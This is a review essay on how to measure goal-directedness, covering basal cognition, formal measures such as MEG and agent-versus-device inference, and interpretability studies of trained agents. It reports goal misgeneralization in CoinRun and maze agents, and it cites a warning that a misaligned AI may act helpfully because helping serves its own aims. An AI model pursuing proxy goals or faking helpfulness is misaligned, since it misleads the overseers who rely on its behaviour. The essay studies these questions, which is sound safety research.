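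Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, also treat cognition as having evolved from a more basic kind of agency. They criticise the intentional stance for treating organisms only *as if* they were agents. In their view organisms really are agents, because they continually produce and maintain themselves and will die if they stop. That gives them goals of their own, whereas a machine has only the goals that people give it. This is a plausible reason to think food matters to a bacterium in a way that warmth doesn't matter to a thermostat. But it has little bearing on whether ascribing beliefs to the bacterium helps to predict what it will do.

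The philosopher Fred Adams denies that bacteria have cognition, because he thinks cognition requires states with conceptual content, the kind that beliefs have, and bacteria have only built-in responses to what they sense. In *A Continuum of Intentionality*, Sims answers that cognitive scientists also study behaviour that doesn't involve concepts. He proposes a scale based on how far into the future an organism's states are directed. The scale runs from states directed at conditions the organism will soon need to seek or avoid, to thoughts that people can have about things far away. Sims adds that even if all organisms have some cognition, not everything they do is cognitive.

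Part of this disagreement is over how to use the word "cognition". Researchers who study basal cognition, the possible cognitive abilities of simple organisms, try to make progress without defining the word. They start with abilities such as memory and learning and look for the mechanisms behind them in many kinds of organism. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims (2025), in *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary*, defend this approach by comparing it with evolutionary developmental biology, which made great progress although biologists never agreed on what "development" means.

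Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims doubt that comparing mechanisms in bacteria and animals will alone transform cognitive science, although some supporters of basal cognition expect it to. In the 1980s biologists were surprised to find that very different animals share Hox genes, which help to lay out the body from head to tail, but the discovery didn't explain why a crab looks so different from a mole. Likewise, finding a mechanism in both bacteria and animals would be only a first step. Researchers would still have to work out whether it came from a common ancestor or evolved more than once.

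They also discuss critics who go further. Loy and colleagues argue that what researchers call learning or memory in organisms without neurons may have little in common with what psychologists study under those names. Carrie Figdor points out that the same mathematical model of feedback can fit very different organisms without showing how their abilities are related. Her point is persuasive, since a feedback model also fits a thermostat. A good fit can show that a cell corrects errors, but not that it does so by thinking.

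### Whether the stance predicts better than the mechanism

Levin thinks experiments should decide whether talk of cells' goals is useful. Such talk should improve prediction and control in new cases, compared with other ways of describing the same cells. In *Can Cells Think?*, an article from the John Templeton Foundation, he says that all scientific description is metaphor and that good metaphors lead to new experiments. Leading to new experiments is an easier standard to meet. Thinking of a cell as an agent might lead a biologist to an experiment that reveals a simple mechanism, which then predicts everything the cell does. The metaphor would have been useful even though the intentional stance predicted no better than the mechanism.

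For *E. coli*, the mechanism already predicts behaviour better than the intentional stance does. Someone who thinks the cell wants food should expect it to swim toward what it can eat. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims toward some chemicals it can't use as food but not toward some that it can. One could say that the cell mistakes the useless chemicals for food, but one would also have to say that it can't learn from going hungry, as a rational agent eventually would. Someone who knows which chemicals the receptors detect can predict Adler's results without these extra assumptions.

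For a fox, by contrast, the intentional stance predicts more than known physical accounts do. Suppose a researcher blocks the entrance to a burrow where the fox has just seen a rabbit. The stance predicts that the fox will look for another way in, wait or dig. No known account of its nerves and muscles would group these responses together or predict that the fox will give them up if the rabbit runs into the open behind it.

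A fair test of cells would be similar. Researchers would have to state in advance what form a tissue should reach, and then disturb it in new ways. They could also disable the mechanism that normally produces that form. If other mechanisms repeatedly took over and produced the same result, as in the enlarged kidney cells, predictions based on the goal would succeed where predictions based on any one mechanism failed. But if one local rule explained both the successes and the failures, the goal would add little to our predictions. For example, a model of signals between neighbouring tissues might correctly predict that a tadpole's eye will stay in the wrong place if it starts too far from the rest of the face, while a prediction that the face will always become normal would be less accurate.

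Both sides should also predict when the tissue will fail. Otherwise someone could explain a normal face by the tissue's goal and an abnormal one by its mistaken beliefs, and no result could count against the intentional stance.

Chis Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, suggest that the mark of cognition is how efficiently a living system searches a very large number of possibilities. This would be easier to measure than beliefs. But methylation is what enables a bacterium climbing a gradient to find food more efficiently than one swimming at random. Comparing an organism with a random search can show that it is good at reaching some result. To show that the intentional stance predicts its behaviour better than knowledge of the mechanism does, researchers would have to compare predictions made from each.

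## Measuring how well a goal explains behaviour

Comparing the intentional stance fairly with knowledge of a mechanism requires stating exactly what each predicts. Since 2018, several researchers, mostly in artificial intelligence, have turned that comparison into a calculation. An observer lists some possible goals, works out what a system pursuing each would do, and measures how well each prediction matches what the system actually does. The work is unfinished, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) still calls for definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure whether an AI system has either.

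### Agent or device?

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) calculate the probability that a system is an agent from its inputs and outputs alone. Describing a system as a device means giving a rule that links its inputs directly to its outputs, while describing it as an agent means naming a goal and working out which outputs would serve it. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. The go-playing program AlphaGo contained a network that played well even without searching ahead. Describing that network as a device takes a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas the agent description, "it wants to win", is very short.

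The observer gives a weight to every device description she is willing to consider. M_d is the weighted average of the probabilities that these devices would produce the observed behaviour, and M_g is the same average for agents. If she starts out thinking that an agent and a device are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Averaging prevents a very flexible set of descriptions from automatically scoring best. A set that could fit almost anything spreads its probability over many behaviours, so it assigns little probability to the one that occurred.

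Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as an agent, the triangle wants to reach one of the balloons and takes a best step towards it except when it makes a mistake. Described as a device, it responds only to what is in front of it and to its own last move. Those two inputs combine into 24 possible situations, and with four moves to choose from in each, the triangle could follow any of nearly 300 trillion fixed rules.

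The middle columns below give −ln M_d and −ln M_g, so a lower number means a better prediction.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | nearly 0 |
| Followed the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | nearly 0 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 0.999 |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | nearly 1 |
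| Headed for magenta, then went to green | 64.49 | 30.30 | nearly 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

For the direct path to the magenta balloon, the difference is 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85. Since e^6.85 is about 940, the odds are about 940 to 1 that the triangle is an agent. The calculation assumes that the triangle is either an agent or a device, so the odds can favour one hypothesis even when both predict the path poorly. For the random path, the odds favour a device, but giving each move an equal chance would have scored 100 × ln 4, or about 139, which is better than either hypothesis scored.

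For the path that changed direction, the result also depends on whether the observer allows the goal to change along the way. The agent's score is 30.30 if the goal can change. If the observer assumes a single goal throughout, the agent's score is 92.14 and the device scores much better.

Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case, because the rule "heat when the room is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near the set point" are about equally simple. This agrees with Bennett's view that saying a thermostat has a goal adds nothing to a description of when it switches.

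### A mouse with two paths

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal with pure chance instead of with a set of devices. They start with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is. For every level of success that the system could reach, they find the policy that reaches that level on average and is otherwise as random as possible. Such a policy has maximum entropy, which means that it assumes nothing about the system beyond how well it does. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is

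MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ ( ln π′(d | o) − ln(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, and π′ is any maximum-entropy policy for the utility function U. The sum is over the system's decisions, and in each one the system observes o and takes option d out of n options. E_π is the average over what the system actually does. The result is in nats, units of information based on natural logarithms.

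In their example, a mouse stands between two paths, and cheese is equally likely to be at the end of either. The mouse can tell where it is. Let p be the probability that the mouse goes toward the cheese and q the probability that π′ gives to its doing so. Then the quantity to maximise is

p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q) + ln 2

This is largest when q = p, so

- a mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0 + ln 2, or about 0.69;
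- a mouse that does so 80 percent of the time scores −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19;
- a mouse that chooses at random scores −0.69 + 0.69 = 0.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as easy to predict from where the cheese is. MacDermott and colleagues accept this but mention that one could make the score negative for any system that does worse than chance.

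Because MEG allows every level of success, doubling all the utilities does not change the score. If the observer instead assumed a fixed degree of rationality, doubling them would make the mouse look more goal-directed, even though its behaviour and goal had not changed. The maximum MEG score grows with the number of decisions, reaching 6.9 for ten choices between two paths, so scores from different tasks are not directly comparable.

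An observer who doesn't know the goal can choose some features of the outcome, try many utility functions over them and take the highest score any of them gets. MacDermott and colleagues did this in a simulated grid where wind can blow the agent over a cliff. They widened the target from one square to four and computed the best policy each time. The score for the stated goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because a larger target is easier to hit by accident. When they used a neural network to search for the goal that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The best policy headed for the nearest target squares, so it looked like it was pursuing a narrower goal than the one it was computed for.

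MEG compares a goal only with chance, so a thermostat that always heats a cold room and never heats a warm one scores the full 0.69 for each decision, the same as the perfect mouse. A high score is therefore good evidence of goal-directed behaviour in the broad sense, but it does not show that attributing a goal predicts the behaviour better than describing a simple mechanism would.

The score also depends on which conditions the observer includes. While the food is good, a rat that presses from habit and a rat that presses for the food both press every time, and both score 0.69. Suppose instead that the food is good half the time and sickening half the time, that the rats can tell which, and that the proposed goal is to eat good food and avoid bad. The rat that presses only for good food still scores 0.69, but the habitual rat presses regardless, so it acts in line with the goal only half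 the time and scores 0. MEG can therefore distinguish the two rats, as a devaluation test does, but only if somebody has varied the value of the food. MacDermott and colleagues note that their measure covers only the conditions in which the system has been running, and that a goal may stop predicting its behaviour elsewhere.

### Attributing goals to a stochastic process

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) ask which goals and beliefs an observer could attribute to a system without contradiction. They treat the system as a stochastic process, whose next step may depend partly on chance. They use only the probability of each output after each history of inputs and outputs.

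The observer then imagines an environment that responds to these outputs and sometimes signals success, although the system never receives the signal. McGregor and colleagues call this a teleo-environment. It represents both what the system believes about its surroundings and what it is trying to do. The observer may attribute a teleo-environment to the system if no other policy would be more likely to succeed at least once in it. This test does not depend on the real environment, so the attributed beliefs can be false.

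Beliefs attributed in this way change over time in a slightly surprising way. Suppose a sailor in trouble has made a radio call with a 90 percent chance of reaching the coastguard and has heard nothing back. If the radio works, help is already coming and a second call would add nothing. If it is broken, only a flare will bring help. She should therefore fire the flare, and in doing so she acts as though she were certain that the radio is broken.

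McGregor and colleagues prove that an observer can always update the attributed beliefs by Bayes' rule, provided that the update also assumes the system has not yet succeeded, which they call value-laden filtering. The observer can also redescribe the environment so that success occurs at most once, and then ordinary updating works. Both descriptions fit everything the sailor does, but on the second she thinks her call has probably got through and fires the flare in case it hasn't.

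The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), proves that a policy is the only optimal one for some teleo-environment exactly when it is deterministic. For any deterministic policy, the observer can imagine an environment in which any departure from that policy makes success impossible. A policy that involves chance is a mixture of deterministic policies. If the mixture is optimal, each policy in it must also be optimal, so the mixture cannot be the only optimal policy.

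This can change if the system's abilities are limited. Suppose a driver must take the second of two exits but cannot remember whether he has passed the first. If he always turns off, he takes the wrong exit, and if he never does, he misses both. If he turns off at random with a probability of one half at each exit, he succeeds a quarter of the time, which is the best a driver with no memory can do.

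The theorem makes it harder to identify agents by their behaviour, because even a clock counts as perfectly rational if it is said to believe that it must move its hands exactly as it does or fail for ever. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such an attribution will ever be useful, but they admit that their framework cannot rank better attributions above worse ones. They see the result as a challenge to Orseau and colleagues, who reached definite verdicts in the grid partly because they considered only four goals, none of which was "move exactly like this". A method based on behaviour needs to restrict the goals it considers or penalise complicated ones.

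None of this involves looking inside the system, so a person and Block's imagined look-up machine would receive the same goals and beliefs if they behaved alike. Earlier work in the same line of research did use internal states. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (2021) assigns a set of beliefs to each internal state and requires the beliefs to change according to Bayes' rule whenever the state changes. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add a goal and require the system's actions to be the best ones for that goal, given those beliefs. Two machines that behave alike could then differ in which interpretations they allow. But, as with the beliefs ascribed to the two-state thermostat, a consistent interpretation doesn't show that the machine represents its goal.

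### Training a classifier

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, wanted a measure that would be cheaper to compute. They first generate two sets of policies, one in which each policy is the best for some randomly chosen rewards, and one in which the policies themselves are random. A classifier, a program that sorts examples into groups, then learns to tell the sets apart. If it gives a policy a probability c of having come from the rewarded set, the policy's goal-directedness is

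G = c / (1 − c)

A policy scores 1 when the classifier's output is c = 0.5, and 4 when c = 0.8. In other versions, Xu and Rivera use sparse rewards, which are given for only a few states or moves. These rewards stand in for simple goals and should favour policies that look several steps ahead.

In random environments with ten states, the best clue to whether a policy was made for rewards was whether it ever settled permanently in one state. Policies made for rewards did this less often and tended to pass through states with more ways out. However, the classifiers could not reliably distinguish policies made for sparse rewards from those made for ordinary rewards.

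Xu and Rivera altered trained policies for a simulated taxi so that whenever the taxi would have stayed in place, it had an even chance of moving instead. To their surprise, the classifier rated the altered policies as more goal-directed than the originals. The most likely explanation is that it had learned to detect frequent movement, which often accompanies the pursuit of rewards but can occur without it.

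They also trained classifiers on the activations of a language model, the values the network computes while processing text. They trained versions of Llama-2-7B further on mathematics problems, giving one version feedback on a single randomly chosen token (a word or piece of a word) in each text and another version feedback on every token. A classifier that had learned to distinguish these two also worked on versions trained with a different set of problems, and it placed a version with feedback on ten tokens in between. The activations evidently retain some information about how the model was trained. But feedback on few tokens is only an analogy for a goal that seldom yields reward, and nobody had shown independently that the one-token version was more goal-directed.

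Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, report a failure of the same general approach. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, but their classifiers did no better than chance at telling from a network's weights which task it had learned. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, since many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. This is a good reason to be cautious about reading goals from raw weights, but it is weaker evidence about activations, and sorting points into two groups is hardly a goal in the sense that matters here.

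### Missing cheese and immovable stones

Rajcic and Søgaard mainly criticise the kind of measure that MacDermott and colleagues propose. They point out that if there is no cheese in the grid, every policy is equally good at getting it, so wandering about is indistinguishable from looking for cheese. The same holds for a stone that cannot move, and for a mouse that will end up in a black hole whichever way it goes.

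MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect, which answers all three cases as far as the score is concerned. When every policy does equally well, the most random policy at that level of success chooses entirely at random, so it predicts behaviour no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may deal with the stone, but they think the black hole depends on how the situation is modelled, since the mouse's choice does lead to different states. However, the result holds as long as those states are equally good, so the black hole also scores 0. Rajcic and Søgaard also object that if every behaviour scores 0, then every behaviour is equally goal-directed toward the missing cheese. This is true but not a problem, because a score of 0 means that none of them is directed toward it at all.

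The missing cheese reveals a weakness in MEG, though not quite the one that Rajcic and Søgaard describe. A mouse that searches every corner for cheese that someone has taken away also scores 0, as would the explorer looking for El Dorado, because MEG computes success in the actual environment, where nothing the mouse does can succeed. McGregor and colleagues avoid this problem by using the environment that the system supposedly believes it is in. *Math for AI safety* likewise describes a drone with a mislabelled map, whose model of the world doesn't match the world. However, an observer who is free to invent beliefs can fit many more goals to the same behaviour.

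### Doing one's best

A low score can also come from lack of ability. Suppose the mouse that reaches the cheese 80 percent of the time has a poor sense of smell and always goes where the smell seems strongest. It is trying as hard as it can, but MEG gives it 0.19 if the observer records only where the cheese was. (If she records what the mouse smelled on each occasion, it scores 0.69.)

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate effort from ability by dividing:

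goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result given its abilities − random result)

For the mouse with the poor nose, the measure is (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.5) = 1. For a mouse with a perfect nose and the same record, it is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. For the stone, the numerator and denominator are both zero, so the measure is undefined, which seems right. Rajcic and Søgaard agree that a measure of this kind could in theory deal with such cases.

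Everitt and colleagues applied it to eight language models in the spring of 2025. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gave slightly different readings each time. The researchers estimated each model's ability from a separate task in which it only had to find the height of one block. All the models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task. One model wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but did not do so. No model made full use of its abilities on the tower task, though two came close.

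These models are now old, so the method matters more than the results. The method works only if a task divides into parts that can be tested separately, and if the system understands how the parts fit together. It also measures effort only toward the goal in the instructions, so a model trained to finish quickly might score poorly even if it pursued that aim very well.

### How finely to specify a goal

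Rajcic and Søgaard also ask what the mouse is supposed to want. It might be this piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow or an end to hunger. Adding a condition to any proposed goal gives a more specific one, and they see no general way to tell which of the two the system has.

Experiments can answer some of these questions. With cheese at the end of one path and nothing at the end of the other, "cheese" and "something yellow" both score 0.69. If the experimenter puts yellow wax on the second path and the mouse still always goes to the cheese, "cheese" still scores 0.69 but "something yellow" scores 0, because both paths now lead to something yellow. Such experiments don't always leave only one candidate, as with the plankton that follow the light and the simulated cliff, where the best policy for a wide target looked like pursuit of a narrow one. This can matter in practice. *A Behavioural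 and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that an AI system with the wrong aims may behave helpfully because helping serves those aims.

Conditioning on ability does not answer this objection, since a mouse can try equally hard for cheese and for yellow things. The objection therefore still applies to any claim to have found the one true goal, but it is weaker against the claim that one goal predicts behaviour better than another over a stated range of conditions.

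### Two mice

If two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each may depend on the other's policy. For example, a mouse that sees its rival turn away from the cheese has to work out whether the rival is bluffing or has lost the scent. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the diagrams behind MEG assume a single agent, and that methods for several agents quickly require too much computation as the number of possible decisions grows.

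An observer can avoid some of this by treating the second mouse as part of the first one's surroundings. If the second mouse's policy is fixed and she knows it, she can compute the first mouse's score as before. This fails when each mouse would adjust to a change in the other's policy, and in that case the objection remains largely unanswered. But a quantity can be hard to compute without being subjective. The rules of chess determine which opening moves are best, even though nobody can calculate them by checking every possible game.

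### Is the measure subjective?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective, because a score measures only how well a chosen model fits a system. The researchers who devised the measures largely agree that this is what the scores measure. Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective, and MacDermott and colleagues say that MEG measures the evidence that a given set of variables provides. But a score can depend on a model without being a matter of opinion. Once the observer has specified the goal, the options and the conditions, anyone will calculate the same score of 0.19 for the mouse that succeeds 80 percent of the time. A mouse whose moves are truly random scores 0 for every possible goal.

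The choice of what to include can often be tested too. If one observer thinks the triangle in the grid can change its goal and another thinks it cannot, they will predict different moves, and more observation can show who is right. Dennett thought of real patterns in this way, as something people choose to look for but cannot simply invent.

More observation does not always settle whether a system is an agent or a device. Suppose one description of each kind predicts everything the system does, and the observer gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. New data will then support both equally, so the odds between them will depend only on their lengths. If the thermostat takes 20 bits to describe as an agent and 22 as a device, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of an agent, and a slightly different language for writing descriptions could reverse them. For the go-playing network,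 the difference in length may be so large that no small change of language would reverse the odds.

Even that verdict depends on what counts as a device. Orseau and colleagues note that in a rich enough language, a device description can include a program that works out the best action for any goal. The device description then needs to be longer than the agent description by at most the length of that program. They suggest also penalising descriptions that take a long time to compute. A simpler remedy is to restrict devices to direct rules from inputs to outputs, as they did in the grid. The restriction is a choice, but a sensible one, because the question was whether assuming a goal predicts behaviour better than a direct rule does. Under that restriction, calling the go-playing network an agent is no more subjective than calling one description shorter than another, though whether to call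 the thermostat an agent remains largely a matter of choice.

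## Trained machines whose goals are not written down

Researchers can read every number inside a trained neural network and change any of them while it runs, so a network is much easier to experiment on than an ant. Its goal may still not be obvious, even though its designers chose what to reward. The reward is part of the training program, and the finished network may contain nothing that represents it.

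### What a reward does to a network

In reinforcement learning, the training program lets a network act, scores the results with a number called a reward, and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Suppose a very simple network moves either left or right, and its probability of moving right is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

where θ is its only weight. After each move to the right, a common training rule adds to θ the amount

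α × (r − b) × (1 − p)

Here r is the reward that followed, b is the reward the training program expected, and α sets the size of the adjustment. If θ starts at 0, then p is 0.5. With α = 0.1, r = 10 and b = 5, θ rises to 0.25 and p to 0.56. The network is now more likely to move right, but it has not stored the number 10 or any record of what produced it. If the designers had doubled r and b and halved α, the network would be in the same state.

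After training, the designers can delete the reward function and the network will go on choosing moves as before. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an online essay of 2022, gives the example of a reward for picking up trash. It recommends thinking of this reward as strengthening whatever in the network led to the trash being picked up, such as its ways of recognising trash, rather than as expressing how good it is to have the trash put away. This describes the mechanism accurately, but it doesn't predict what the network will do when the trash looks different.

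### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gave the agent a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

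Counting how often the agent got the coin could have hidden this failure. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, reports that an agent trained this way got the coin in 59.13 percent of the test levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

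It is not obvious which goal an observer taking the intentional stance should ascribe to the agent. In Dennett's procedure, the observer works out what a system ought to want partly from its purpose. The designers wanted an agent that collects coins, so she would ascribe a desire for the coin, and her predictions would succeed until somebody moved it. She could then keep ascribing that desire and also ascribe a false belief, for instance that the real coin is always at the far end, but it is simpler to suppose that the agent never wanted the coin.

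That still leaves several possible goals. The agent might be trying to reach the wall at the end of the level, or just to go right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and passed through it every time.

The critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, guides training but does not choose moves. Its estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. The critic and the policy had therefore come to respond to different things, neither of which was the coin.

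"Go right" is the best description of the agent's goal so far, but it is a direction rather than an end state. A further experiment could use a level where the agent has to detour left before it can go right, similar to the barrier test that Reid and colleagues gave slime moulds. If the agent took the detour, "reach the far end" would be a better description.

Observing the agent on the original training levels could not have shown whether it was pursuing the coin or just going right, because on those levels going right was the best way to get the coin. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in only 2 percent of the training levels, the resulting agent was much better at pursuing it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find it anywhere in the level.

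The agent that ran past the coin still acted purposefully. In a simple grid, Langosco and colleagues applied the agent-or-device calculation of Orseau and colleagues to a policy that kept going to where its goal used to be. The calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that the policy was an agent. An observer can therefore have very strong evidence that a system has some goal and still be wrong about which goal it has.

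### Editing the cheese

Langosco and colleagues also trained networks to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the internals of one of them. In training, the cheese had always been in the five-by-five square region at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner forked, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4 percent of the time. Three distances, including the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted the outcome with 82.4 percent accuracy.

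About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected these channels and found eleven whose activity followed the cheese when they moved it. To test whether the network used these eleven, for each of 200 mazes they replaced the channels' activations with those from a run on a second maze. This changed the most likely move at the fork in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. So the channels affect the mouse's choices mainly, though not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

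Mini and colleagues then changed a single activation out of 32,768, setting one point in one channel to a high value. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this control, they removed the cheese, chose a target square and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct path there. In 13-by-13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. At those averages, the mouse would follow a ten-step path without deviating 1.3 percent and 2.6 percent of the time, respectively. Putting real cheese on the target worked better than either edit, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese.

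Mini and colleagues call the eleven channels goal representations, but their experiments are better evidence that the channels represent where the cheese is. The edited network behaves like a mouse that wants cheese as much as ever but is mistaken about its location. In another experiment, they measured the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted it. The mouse pursued the cheese much less, but the effect was often the same as preventing the network from detecting cheese there.

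The channels both indicate a place and draw the mouse toward it, like what Millikan called pushmi-pullyu representations. A devaluation test could show whether the network represents the cheese's value separately from its position, but an experimenter can't teach this network that the cheese has gone bad because it no longer learns once training ends.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

A network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban has much richer internal states. The player must push four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid and cannot pull them, so one careless push may make the puzzle impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether a Sokoban agent had learned to plan, even though its designers had given it no explicit model of the game. The agent had learned from 250 million moves.

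Bush and colleagues guessed that the network's plan might include, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict these directions from the network's activations at that square. Each probe had only 160 adjustable numbers, so it could hardly work out a solution by itself. The probes did far better than similar classifiers that saw only the board.

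The decoded directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes seemed to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. In some puzzles the network first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for the first five moves, the decoded plans became more accurate during those moves.

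To test whether the plans affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels for the player's own route and 200 for the route of a box. Each level had a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They edited the agent's activations by adding numbers that, according to the probes, meant "never" for squares on the short route and pointed the first step toward the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size using untrained, random probes.

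| Layer edited | Player's route: trained probe | Player's route: random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The success of the random edits varied widely between probes, but the trained probes did better in every comparison. This is strong evidence that the network's plans guide what it does. Early in training, the agent also began to solve more puzzles when given extra time at about the stage when the probes could decode its plans well.

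Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the mechanism in a similar Sokoban network. Some channels store future moves. The connections between these channels encode how each move changes a position, which lets them extend a route one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along the route and erase its last few steps, so that another route can replace it. The network therefore learned part of a model of the game without being given one.

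These studies found representations of means. A decoded plan represents which way a box will go, and it can be wrong, as the blocked routes were. It is harder to find a separate state that represents the boxes being on the targets. The targets are visible on the board, and the network builds routes backward from them because training shaped its connections that way. The goal of covering the targets may therefore be tacit in the planning process, even though the plans are explicit.

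### A language model in a grid

Language models can receive a goal in words. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, by Arghal, Chen and colleagues, examined GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model that OpenAI released in 2025. The model saw the whole grid as text and had to reach a goal square, reasoning in words before each step. The grids were 7 to 15 squares on a side and ranged from open floors to dense mazes. The model made ten attempts at each of ten grids for every combination of size and density, for a total of 3,000 attempts.

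The model chose an optimal step every time on open grids but only 66.6 percent of the time in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal.

Without a door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 percent of attempts, and three quarters of its wrong steps were toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned, from descriptions of games, that keys lead to progress. An observer who attributed to the model only the goal in its instructions would miss this tendency.

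They then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations just before it began to reason. A small neural-network probe identified about 70 percent of the squares correctly. On 11 by 11 grids it reached 75.7 percent, compared with 39.1 percent for a linear probe. The reconstructed maps were blurred, usually placing the model and the goal within about two squares of their real positions but showing the walls poorly.

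The model's behaviour agreed fairly well with the map decoded from its internal states. Averaged over the grid sizes, 82.5 percent of its steps were best steps on that map. Of the steps that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9 percent were correct on the decoded one. Many of the mistakes may therefore have come from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal, just as a displaced ant follows its record to the wrong place.

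However, the decoded maps predicted the model's steps slightly less well than the real grid, on which 86.9 percent of the steps were correct. Arghal and colleagues think this is because they reduced each blurred position to a single square. When they allowed several candidate squares, the decoded maps fitted more steps than the real grid, but this also makes it easier for a step to count as correct. The figure for mistakes would be more persuasive if compared with one for maps with the goal shifted at random, because some wrong steps will fit a wrong map by chance.

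The activations also carried information about future steps. A decoder predicted the next step correctly 41.5 percent of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5 percent afterwards. The best result for five steps in a row was 7.3 percent, from activations before reasoning. Random guessing would get all five right about 0.1 percent of the time, but if paths continue straight 70 percent of the time, guessing one direction and repeating it would be right about 6 percent of the time. The evidence that the activations encode the next step is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they encode a long plan.

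The results diverged most clearly when Arghal and colleagues altered the activations. They moved the goal or the model's position in the grid, ran the model on the different versions, and copied activations between runs. Changing a single layer at the places where the probes had read the map did not affect which step the model chose. The choice changed only when they altered every layer at once, and only at the words describing the grid or just before the answer. A probe can find information that the model does not use at that point. The case for a causally important internal plan is therefore weaker here than in the Sokoban agent, although these experiments were preliminary.

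### The form and the meaning of a goal

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) offer a way to compare these findings. They describe goals as representations with two main properties: they direct behaviour rationally, and they combine with other goals and new knowledge. For example, a runner who wants to complete a marathon and avoid injury will build up her training slowly. If she learns that stretching prevents injuries, she will start to stretch.

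Combining two goals can lead to different behaviour from combining the behaviours that serve each goal. Suppose a large cheese lies straight ahead of a rat, with a small cheese on either side. The best route to the large cheese and the left one bends left, and the best route to the large cheese and the right one bends right. If the rat averages these routes, it may walk straight ahead and miss both small cheeses. To collect all three, it has to combine the goals first and then work out a route.

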